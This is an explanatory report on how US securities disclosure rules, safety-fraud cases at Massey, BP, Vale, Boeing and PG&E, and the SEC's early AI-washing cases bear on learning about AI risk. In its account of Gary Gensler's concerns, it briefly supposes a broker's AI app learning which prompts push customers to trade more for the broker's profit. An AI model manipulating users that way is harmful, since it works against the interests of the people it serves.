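# Securities disclosure law and AI-washing enforcement as sources of information about AI risk

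## What securities law makes companies say, and what it punishes

Securities are shares, bonds and other investments that people can trade. In the United States, two statutes passed after the 1929 stock-market crash still govern what a company must tell the people who buy them. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading and the reports a company must file while it continues. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes and enforces the detailed rules. Companies must disclose information, but investors, rather than the SEC, judge whether an investment is a good one. A company that misleads investors faces penalties or lawsuits.

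Artificial intelligence enters this system partly through the claims firms make to attract investors and clients. Some firms have engaged in AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims to these audiences about their use of AI or what their AI can do. AI also enters through the companies that build and fund it. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The listed companies that finance or supply such developers (here, their "backers") include Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, which have filed reports with the SEC for years. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in 2026.

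### Who files, and what the filings contain

A company must file regular reports if it sells shares to the public, lists them on a US exchange, or grows past a certain size. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) puts that threshold at more than $10 million in total assets plus a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not "accredited" (wealthy or professional) investors. The company may exclude from that count anyone who received their shares under an employee compensation plan. A start-up can therefore pay thousands of staff in stock, raise billions from professional investors and still file none of the reports described below.

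Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which must go to everyone who is offered the shares. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the prospectus describes the company's business, finances, management and risk factors, and includes audited accounts. Another part contains exhibits and other information that the company files with the SEC but need not deliver to buyers. The company must also add any other information needed to keep these disclosures from being misleading.

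Public companies then file an annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* lists its topics in their set order: the business, the risk factors, significant lawsuits, management's discussion of the results, audited financial statements, and exhibits such as material contracts. One item deals solely with mine safety violations, but none deals with AI. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the report. The SEC does not vouch for the report's accuracy, but its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years and may send the company comments.

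After each of the first three quarters, the company files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. It contains accounts that an outside accountant has reviewed but need not audit, and updates on risk factors and legal proceedings, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead, which would cut interim reports from three a year to one. In September, Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reported that observers widely expected final rules soon, despite considerable opposition. The change was still a proposal in late November. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the SEC overstated the benefits of the change and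 understated its harms.

Some events require a company to file a current report, Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days, rather than wait for the next periodic report. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists among these events a material contract outside the ordinary course of business, a bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a top executive. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director provides about it. This requirement would cover a director's resignation over the release of a dangerous model, but not a safety researcher's.

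Material cyberattacks have their own item, and the filing deadline starts to run only when the company decides that the incident is material. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) carries a statement by the head of the SEC's disclosure division, who distinguished these incidents from minor or unassessed ones, which companies can report under a voluntary item for "other events". The SEC guide lists no item for an AI failure, so a company whose model did serious damage would have to file quickly only if the consequences fell under another item.

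### What Regulation S-K requires

Regulation S-K sets the rules for everything in these documents except the financial statements. Three of its items matter most for learning about AI risk.

Item 105, as amended by the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), requires a company to disclose its risk factors, the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must explain how each factor affects it and group the factors under headings. Risks that could apply to any investment go at the end under a separate caption. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC made these changes partly to discourage repetition and immaterial detail.

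Item 103 covers legal proceedings. For each material pending case, the company must state the court or agency, the date the case began, the main parties, the facts alleged and the relief sought. It must give similar information about any case it knows a government authority is contemplating.

Item 303 governs management's discussion of the results. It requires a company to disclose known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on its revenue or income. It comes closest of the three to requiring a forecast, because a company that expects a trend to hurt its results must disclose it before the effect appears in the accounts.

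According to the SEC guide to the annual report, risk factors in practice describe the risks themselves and leave out how the company addresses them. A reader may learn that a model could cause harm but not how the company tests it. A well-drafted risk factor also helps a company defend itself against investors who later sue over a failed prediction, according to a practice guide from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A company therefore has reason to list a danger whether or not its managers worry about it, so the mere presence of an AI warning is weak evidence of what managers believe.

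### Materiality

Nearly every duty above depends on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a document that asked shareholders to vote on a sale of their company's assets. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder choosing how to vote, or, put another way, that such a shareholder would see it as significantly altering the total mix of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's test, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important, as too loose.

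Marshall reasoned that a low bar would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia. That concern persists in current policy. Atkins (2026) cited the same opinion in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* when he described the SEC staff's comprehensive review of the regulation. By November the SEC had proposed to reduce what companies must disclose about executive pay, although existing requirements remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

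The *TSC* test works well enough for facts. It is harder to apply to events that may never happen, and the Court turned to those in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied that it was in merger talks and later announced a merger with Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold between the first denial and the announcement sued. They claimed, as NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* recounts, that the denials had held the share price down. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected any such bright line, carried the *TSC* standard over to fraud cases, and adopted a balancing test for uncertain events:

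**weight of an uncertain event = P × M**

P is the probability that the event will occur, and M is the magnitude of its effect, measured against the company's activity as a whole. For a 2 percent chance of a $50 billion loss, the product is $1 billion. Almost any investor would want to know about that risk at a company worth $5 billion, where it equals a fifth of the company's value, but at a company worth $3 trillion it is only about 0.03 percent. The Court set no numerical threshold, so a judge or jury weighs the product on the facts of each case.

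Unlikely disasters, including those caused by AI, can pass this test if they are large enough, but M is the magnitude for the company and its investors. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so M could be small for a catastrophe that harmed almost only people outside the company.

### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Investors who allege that a company misled them rely mainly on two provisions. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the 1934 Act, is the general rule against fraud in buying or selling securities. Its text, reproduced in Carlton Fields' *Report on the Possible Impact of Halliburton II*, bars schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and any practice that operates as a fraud. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which is narrower and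 harsher, makes a company and the people who helped it go public liable for a misleading registration statement.

The main difference is that private Rule 10b-5 claims require scienter, meaning intent to deceive or severe recklessness about the truth, while Section 11 claims do not. The Supreme Court required intent in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), and lower courts have also accepted severe recklessness.

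| | Private claim under Rule 10b-5 | Claim under Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere, if it is connected with a purchase or sale of securities: a filing, a press release, an interview | In a registration statement |
| What the plaintiff must show is wrong | A false statement or half-truth about a material fact | The same, or silence about a material fact that the rules required |
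| Scienter | Yes | No |
| Reliance on the statement | Yes, though courts presume it for shares in an efficient market | Generally no |
| Loss | The plaintiff must prove a loss and prove that the misstatement caused it | The defendant can reduce damages by proving that something else caused the loss |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the security | People who bought shares issued under that registration statement, including later buyers who can trace their shares to it |
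| Whom they can sue | The company and the individuals who made the statement or took part in the scheme | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters (the banks that sell the offering), and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified |

Directors, underwriters and experts can avoid liability under Section 11 by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. The company is liable for a materially false registration statement even if it acted in good faith. Everyone involved in a listing therefore has a strong motive to check the prospectus closely, which makes it better evidence than a blog post by the same company. The tracing requirement somewhat weakens the threat of liability. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers who sue must show that their shares were issued under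 the misleading registration statement, which is hard to prove once other shares are also trading.

Courts dismiss many claims because the statement was puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Calling a product "world-class" is puffery, but saying that an outside laboratory tested it in March is a factual claim that someone can check. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. Risk factors can be half-truths. In a 2021 case about a data exposure at Google, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

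Securities law treats predictions separately. The safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings. It also protects speakers if the plaintiff cannot show they knew the prediction was false. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits and does not cover initial public offerings. A company going public must instead rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, cited by Lowenstein Sandler, under which courts protect projections that carry suitable warnings.

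### Who enforces the rules

The SEC brings civil cases, in which it can seek fines, the return of profits, court orders against further violations, and bans on serving as an officer or director. It does not have to prove that any investor relied on a statement or lost money. For some claims under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, it has to prove only negligence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). It can also act against a company just for leaving out something a form required.

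The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt. An individual convicted under the 1934 Act faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors and the SEC often pursue the same conduct in parallel.

Investors themselves bring class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone who traded during the alleged deception. *Basic* made these suits practical. The Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so judges may presume that anyone who traded at that price relied on the company's statements. In 1995, Congress made the suits harder to pursue by requiring plaintiffs to set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Plaintiffs therefore often have to build the complaint from press reports and the accounts of former employees.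 A suit that fails at this stage may reveal little that was not already public.

### No general duty to disclose

All these rules protect investors. They give the public no right to information, and even investors have no right to every material fact. *Basic* states in a footnote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company had a duty to speak. That duty can come from a specific item on a form, or from something the company has already said that would be misleading without further information.

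The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) went further. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of around 3 percent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency decided to cap the sulfur content of ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that the cap was a known trend under Item 303 and that Macquarie's silence was fraud.

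The justices unanimously rejected Moab's theory. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids leaving out facts that a company needs "to make the statements made" not misleading, so a court must first find a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth. The Court also noted that Congress had expressly covered the omission of a required fact in Section 11 but had not done so here.

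Moab and the federal government argued that investors know about Item 303 and so take silence to mean there is nothing to report. Moab also warned that companies would gain broad immunity for hiding what the rules require them to disclose. The U.S. Supreme Court responded that private plaintiffs can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. It is therefore mostly up to the SEC to act when a listed company says nothing at all about a known AI danger. If a registration statement omits a danger that a rule required it to disclose, however, the company can also be liable to its new shareholders.

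Despite these limits, people who study AI risk use filings because they have features that a developer's other publications may lack. Companies file them on a timetable, in a common format, with executives' certifications attached. Under SEC rules, filings become public as soon as they are submitted, through EDGAR, an online database that anyone can search. A reader can compare one year's risk factors with the previous year's and see which warnings a company added or dropped. Exhibits can include contracts between a developer and its backers. False statements in filings can also be punished without an AI statute. If a claim about a model's safety is false and material to investors, the company may be liable under rules that Congress and the SEC wrote long before such models existed.

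## Safety claims as securities fraud in mining, oil and aviation, 2010 to 2023

Long before anyone sued over AI, investors and the SEC used these rules against companies that had given false assurances about the safety of mines, oil wells, dams and aircraft. The rules apply to safety claims as they do to any other factual claim about a business. For example, if a mine operator misreports its accident rate and the mine later explodes, investors who bought shares before the price fell can sue over their losses. The best-known cases involve Massey Energy, BP, Vale, Boeing and PG&E.

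### Massey's accident rate

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had regularly told investors that its rate of injuries causing lost work time was better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that the rate was false because Massey undercounted injuries. Federal mine investigators found that the company kept two sets of books and left hazards out of the official set. In 2012 a federal judge let the shareholders' case proceed. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, settled the case in 2014 for $265 million.

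Prosecutors had less success with a vaguer statement. After the explosion, Massey told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations and that it strove to comply with all regulations at all times. The Justice Department charged Don Blankenship, the former chief executive, with securities fraud over those statements. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the securities charges. Juries do not explain their verdicts, but a company's claim that it strives to comply is much harder to disprove than an injury count.

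The explosion also led Congress, in July 2010, to require mining companies to report their safety violations to investors, which is why their annual reports have an item on mine safety.

### BP before and after the blowout

BP's case began with a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had not made "process safety" (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) a core value, and it made ten recommendations. For the next three years, BP's executives told investors about their progress on them. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for 87 days.

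The SEC's case concerned only what BP told investors after the blowout. In two filings BP put the leak at up to 5,000 barrels a day, and in a third it attributed a similar figure to a government agency. The SEC (2012) alleged that BP already had at least five sets of estimates or data showing a much higher rate, and that its internal data pointed to as many as 146,000 barrels a day. A government task force later estimated the rate at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day. BP agreed to pay $525 million, then the third-largest penalty in the SEC's history. In its announcement, BP stressed that it had made all three filings within one week.

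BP shareholders sued over statements made before and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012), Judge Keith Ellison dismissed claims based on general statements that BP was committed to safety or making progress on it. Quoting an earlier case, he called such statements "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable" to matter to an investor. He treated statements differently when they measured BP's progress against the Baker Panel's recommendations, because a court could compare those recommendations with BP's conduct. The panel had told BP's leaders to match their message on safety with their policies and actions, and the shareholders had alleged enough to suggest that the leaders had not done so.

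Ellison also let the shareholders sue over BP's claims that it could handle a spill. In a response plan filed with the federal offshore regulator, BP wrote that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day. The shareholders put the actual spill at 60,000 barrels a day, of which BP was recovering only 15,000 after 49 days. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP filed it. BP objected that the shareholders had not alleged that it disseminated the plan publicly, but Ellison answered that a publicly available filing was enough for the presumption of reliance from *Basic*. So a safety document written for another regulator can become the basis of a securities case.

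Ellison rejected the shareholders' broader argument that BP's long record of accidents made its statements about managing risk false. He said they had treated the existence of risk as proof that the statements were false. They had identified only one accident that BP allegedly kept from investors, and investors generally know that deepwater wells can blow out. He also found BP's statements about strengthening its safety culture too vague to support a fraud claim, even though the shareholders alleged that BP had fired an engineer for raising concerns that its own ombudsman's office later substantiated.

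The surviving claims then had to qualify for a class action. In *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.* (Higginbotham, 2015), a federal appeals court approved a class of investors who bought after the explosion. They sought the difference between what they paid and what the shares would have sold for had BP disclosed how fast oil was leaking. The court refused to approve a class of investors who bought before the explosion. These investors argued that BP had understated the risk of a catastrophe, which then happened, and they wanted compensation for the whole fall in the share price caused by the spill. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, so the court could not assume that the misstatements had caused everyone's entire loss.

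BP's *Deepwater Horizon* (2016) announced a $175 million settlement with investors who bought after the explosion. Both that settlement and the SEC's penalty concerned an incorrect figure BP gave about the spill after it began. BP paid the class nothing for its three years of assurances about preventing a spill.

### Vale's stability certificates

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Its owner, Vale, one of the world's largest iron-ore producers, sells securities to American investors. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates for the dam. According to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse*, the SEC claimed that Vale knowingly used faulty laboratory data and concealed information from the auditors.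 Vale then cited the certificates in its filings, sustainability disclosures and webinars for investors. Compliance Week's *SEC accuses Vale of safety audit manipulation in 2019 dam collapse* reported that Vale's filings from October 2016 to December 2018 also said the company had found no anomalies in its dams.

Vale did have the certificates it claimed to have, but it had allegedly obtained them by deception, which an investor could not have discovered by asking to see the paperwork. The reliability of an outside audit depends on the data the company gives the auditor.

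Vale denied the allegations when the SEC sued, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims* (2022). It settled before trial, so no jury ruled on them. The settlement consisted of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in returned gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). In the same release, an SEC official warned that companies are as accountable for material falsehoods in their environmental and social disclosures as for those in any other disclosures.

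### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when data from a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. On October 29, 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) draws on the SEC's order to describe what happened inside Boeing over the next month. The company's internal safety board concluded that repeated MCAS activations were an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Engineers decided to redesign the software while airlines kept flying the planes. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, learned of the board's conclusion in mid-November, as his staff were drafting a press release. By November 20 the shares had fallen more than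 11 percent, and Muilenburg complained in an email that Boeing was spending too much time on defense. Some drafts of the release mentioned the software fix, but he suggested removing it. In the final version, Boeing highlighted evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance, left out MCAS and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The shares then rose 4.8 percent.

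A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again forced the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet. In April Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process. He already knew of a chat in which a Boeing employee admitted having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about when MCAS could activate.

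The SEC (2022) found that Boeing and Muilenburg acted negligently. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC used Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, which covers the sale of securities, and noted that Boeing had sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements.

Private investors, who have to show scienter, had more difficulty than the SEC. In *College Retirement Equities Fund, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered 341 statements by Boeing and its executives and allowed claims over 25 of them to proceed, some only in part. Judge Manish Shah dismissed the claim about the same "as safe as any airplane" sentence that the SEC had penalized. He reasoned that investors knew a plane had crashed and would expect loosely optimistic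 statements from an executive afterward. He allowed claims that Boeing and Muilenburg had misled investors by saying existing pilot procedures could deal with an MCAS failure. Boeing's safety board had determined that one such procedure would only reset the software, not switch it off, and the investors alleged that Muilenburg received daily briefings on the investigation.

The SEC objected that Boeing had published the sentence without mentioning the safety board's finding, and Boeing settled before any court ruled on that reasoning. Shah instead asked whether the sentence was specific enough for an investor to rely on. The rise in the share price suggests that investors welcomed the press release, but they may have been responding to the passages that blamed the pilots and the airline.

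### PG&E and the wildfires

Shareholders sued Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large California utility, because it had told them that its clearing of trees near power lines met state rules. After a series of fires in October 2017, state investigators found evidence that PG&E had broken those rules. In November 2018 a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

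PG&E's claim about its trees was as easy to check as Vale's claim about its dams, but PG&E's bankruptcy filing in January 2019 delayed the investors' suit. In 2022 a federal judge halted the suit while the bankruptcy court dealt with related claims, and an appeals court lifted the halt in 2024. Bankruptcy law also ranks shareholders' fraud claims behind those of ordinary creditors, who here included fire victims, so defrauded shareholders may collect little if a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company.

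### Vague claims and checkable ones

The BP and Boeing rulings show where judges draw the line, because each judge sorted a long list of statements about safety.

| Statement | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BP: safety is our top priority | Dismissed | Nothing to measure it against |
| BP: we are carrying out the Baker Panel's recommendations | Allowed | The panel had set out what BP should do |
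| BP: we can recover about 491,721 barrels a day | Allowed | BP recovered 15,000 a day when it mattered |
| Boeing: the 737 MAX is as safe as any airplane | Dismissed | Too general for investors to rely on |
| Boeing: existing procedures can handle an MCAS failure | Allowed | Boeing's own safety board had found otherwise |
| Boeing: recertification involved exhaustive testing at every step | Dismissed | Misleading and material, but no sign that the speaker knew |

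Other courts have drawn a similar line. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* describes a ruling on BP's statements about a pipeline spill in Alaska. The federal appeals court let investors sue over every statement at issue except the chief executive's general remark about "world class" corrosion monitoring and leak detection. Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* covers a case about a fire at a Peabody Energy coal mine. The judge let claims about the fire itself proceed and dismissed the rest as puffery, opinion or protected predictions.

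Courts disagree most about companies' claims that they followed the law. In the Alaska case, the judges let investors sue over BP's statement that management believed the company was in material compliance with environmental laws. But after a methane leak from an Anadarko well caused a deadly explosion at a Colorado home, a Texas court dismissed investors' claims over nearly all of the company's compliance statements. According to Shearman & Sterling, the court held that no reasonable investor would read those statements as a guarantee of full compliance.

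A private suit requires more than a checkable falsehood. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, investors added about 250 more statements to their Illinois case against Boeing. Judge Shah dismissed the claims based on all of them, though he agreed that several were misleading. For example, Boeing had described new channels for reporting safety problems while workers allegedly faced retaliation for using them. Claims over the misleading statements usually failed on scienter, because the investors had not shown that senior executives knew what was happening on the factory floor. Executives who aren't told about safety problems are therefore safer from private suits than those who are briefed on them, although the SEC can still bring a negligence case.

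Shah also took a narrow view of risk factors. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that they warn of future harm and "are not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company." That view is hard to reconcile with the 2021 Google ruling on risks described as hypothetical. But Shah also reasoned that Boeing's filings did acknowledge problems that had already occurred.

### Deaths first, penalties later

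Nearly all of these cases began after fatal accidents. The exceptions, which followed accidents without deaths, are the Alaska pipeline spill, the Peabody fire and the 2024 panel blowout. Private plaintiffs have to show a loss, and a false assurance about safety usually causes one only when something goes wrong. The SEC doesn't have to show a loss, but it acted no earlier. It charged Vale more than three years after the dam collapsed, over certificates that dated back to 2016.

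The sums were small for companies of this size. Boeing had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the second quarter of 2022, according to The Dallas Express, so its $200 million penalty equaled little more than one day's sales. BP's $525 million equaled about five days of profit at its 2008 rate of more than $10 billion a quarter, and less than 1 percent of the $91 billion in market value it lost in the weeks after the explosion. Vale's $55.9 million was at most 1.4 percent of the market value it lost when the dam collapsed. Massey's settlement was proportionally the largest, at nearly 4 percent of the roughly $7.1 billion that Alpha had agreed to pay for the company.

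Companies paid much more in cases over the harm itself. Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the aviation regulator for $2.5 billion, according to Cooley PubCo.

### The argument over disaster suits

Critics call such cases "event-driven" litigation. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine popularized the slogan "everything is securities fraud." Almost any disaster lowers the share price, and almost any company has said something reassuring beforehand, so a lawyer can turn the accident into a claim that the company deceived its investors. Courts share some of this concern. Higginbotham, quoting the Supreme Court, wrote that securities law does not exist to give investors "broad insurance against market losses."

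In 2026, two appeals courts took up whether investors could sue Boeing as a class. In a separate suit over the panel blowout, a trial judge had allowed a class action over dozens of statements made across five years. The appeals court reversed that decision in July because the investors' expert had offered only a "menu of options" for calculating damages without committing to any, according to Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026). In the suit over the two crashes, a court in Illinois approved a class in March. An appeals court agreed in May to review that decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026). Willkie (2026), a law firm that filed a brief on Boeing's side for former SEC officials and law professors, puts the damages claimed in that suit at more than $15 billion,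 over 75 times the SEC's penalty.

The other main criticism is that a company's current shareholders bear the cost of a settlement, since the money comes from the company or its insurers. It goes to people who bought shares while the false statements were in circulation. Many large funds belong to both groups and end up paying themselves, minus lawyers' fees. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made this circularity argument in 2006. It also applies to SEC penalties that go into a fund for harmed investors, as Boeing's and BP's did. The $1 million penalty against Muilenburg himself is a rare exception among these cases. Families of the dead receive nothing from a securities suit unless they also own shares.

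Defenders reply that the cases expose internal records and deter false assurances. The SEC's Boeing order is good evidence for the first point, because it showed how the company's chief executive had helped shape a misleading press release. But other records came out through investigations that were not securities cases. A congressional investigation revealed BP's internal flow estimates, and Boeing's lawyers found the employee chat during a Justice Department inquiry.

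The evidence for deterrence is weaker. According to Crowell & Moring, investors had already sued over another Brazilian dam collapse in 2015, yet the SEC alleged that Vale began manipulating audits at Brumadinho in 2016. In April 2023, seven months after Boeing agreed to its SEC penalty, its new chief executive said that a problem with fuselages had no safety implications. Shah later called that statement misleading, although he found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the chief executive knew it was. Nobody can count the false statements that companies decided not to make, so these examples are not conclusive. They do suggest that a penalty worth a day's revenue is a mild threat. To avoid the next one, companies can also replace accident rates and inspection results with statements about their values, which courts rarely punish and which cost less than improving safety.

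## The first AI-washing cases, 2023 to January 2025

Between March 2024 and January 2025, without waiting for an accident, the SEC brought cases over false or exaggerated AI claims at five small businesses: the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, the recruitment start-up Joonko, the trading firm Rimar Capital and the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, had warned firms for months that such cases were coming.

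### Gensler's warnings and the 2023 proposal

Gensler taught courses on finance and technology at MIT before he joined the SEC. He worried that banks and funds relying on the same few AI models might all make the same mistake at once and set off a financial crisis. He also worried that a broker's app could learn which prompts make customers trade more, which earns the broker money whether or not the customers gain.

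The main AI rule that the SEC proposed under Gensler dealt with the second problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), the July 2023 proposal would have made investment advisers eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest arising from their use of "predictive data analytics". It would have applied to brokers too. A firm would have had to check whether each tool it used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', and remove that effect. The SEC usually relies on disclosure, but under this rule telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough.

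The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two. Critics complained that its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC had not adopted it when Gensler left in January 2025, and withdrew it that June. Adopting it would have done little about AI washing, because it dealt with how a firm's tools affected customers, not whether the firm described those tools truthfully.

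Gensler relied on existing law to address false claims. In a speech at Yale Law School in February 2024, he said companies needed a reasonable basis for their claims about AI and should describe risks specific to their own business. He suggested that they also explain where they used AI and whether they had built or bought it. InvestmentNews' *SEC sues two firms over bogus AI claims* noted that he aimed the warning at publicly traded companies, although the SEC's first cases, a month later, were against money managers.

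Listed companies got more detailed guidance in June 2024 from Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings. In a statement on the division's work, he listed what his staff would consider when they read about AI in a filing:

- whether the company clearly defines what it means by AI and how the technology could improve its results
- whether it describes the material risks and likely effects of AI for its own business, in proportion to their importance, instead of using boilerplate
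- whether it focuses on its current or proposed uses of AI instead of generic buzz
- whether it has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects

A staff statement has no legal force, but Gerding's list gives the staff grounds to ask a developer what it means by a vague warning about AI. The SEC later publishes such exchanges. The list doesn't mention how companies test their models or the results of those tests.

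### Delphia and Global Predictions

On March 18, 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two firms that sold automated investment advice to ordinary savers. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

Delphia, based in Toronto, managed only about $7 million, according to SEC Actions' *This Week In Securities Litigation* (2024). It invited clients to share data from their social media, bank accounts, credit cards and online purchases. From 2019 it told them that its AI learned from this data, and it said on its website that the AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Delphia collected some client data but, according to Mayer Brown, never used any of it in an investment algorithm.

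SEC examiners found these claims during an inspection, and in July 2021 Delphia admitted to them that it had no algorithm that could use client data. The next month it corrected the brochure that advisers must file with the SEC, but left the correction out of the brochure's summary of material changes. It also hired compliance consultants and promised to review its other documents. Yet it kept telling new clients by email that their data was helping to train its algorithm, and it made a similar claim in a press release in November 2022. For two years, then, clients could learn the truth from the official filing but not from the marketing. The SEC blamed a review process in which employees and consultants did not know who was responsible for checking what.

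Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, claimed in 2023 to offer "expert AI-driven forecasts" and to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". It did not offer such forecasts and could not produce documents to support the second claim. The chatbot on its platform only passed on recommendations it had not generated. The firm also made false claims unrelated to AI. Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that it advertised more than $6 billion in assets on its platform while reporting no assets under management. The firm also advertised a tax-saving service that did not exist.

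Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC charged both under Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and two rules under the Act. The Marketing Rule bars advisers from publishing false or misleading advertisements, and the Compliance Rule requires them to have written procedures to prevent violations. None of these charges requires proof of scienter.

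### Why advisers were easier to charge

An investment adviser has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, and the SEC has more power over what advisers say than over what listed companies say. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the SEC need not prove intent to harm clients when an adviser misleads them. The SEC also doesn't have to connect the false claim to a sale of securities, as long as the adviser misled current or prospective clients.

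The Marketing Rule also requires an adviser to be able to back up its material factual claims if the SEC asks. The SEC could therefore challenge Global Predictions' claim to be the first regulated AI adviser by asking the firm for its evidence, without surveying every competitor. Under the Compliance Rule, it could penalize Delphia for poor procedures as well as for the false statements those procedures failed to prevent.

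SEC examiners can inspect a registered adviser's records without suspecting it of anything, which is how they found Delphia's claims. In late 2023 the agency used the same power to ask a range of advisers about their AI. It does not inspect listed companies this way, and its staff usually need a formal investigation to obtain those companies' internal documents.

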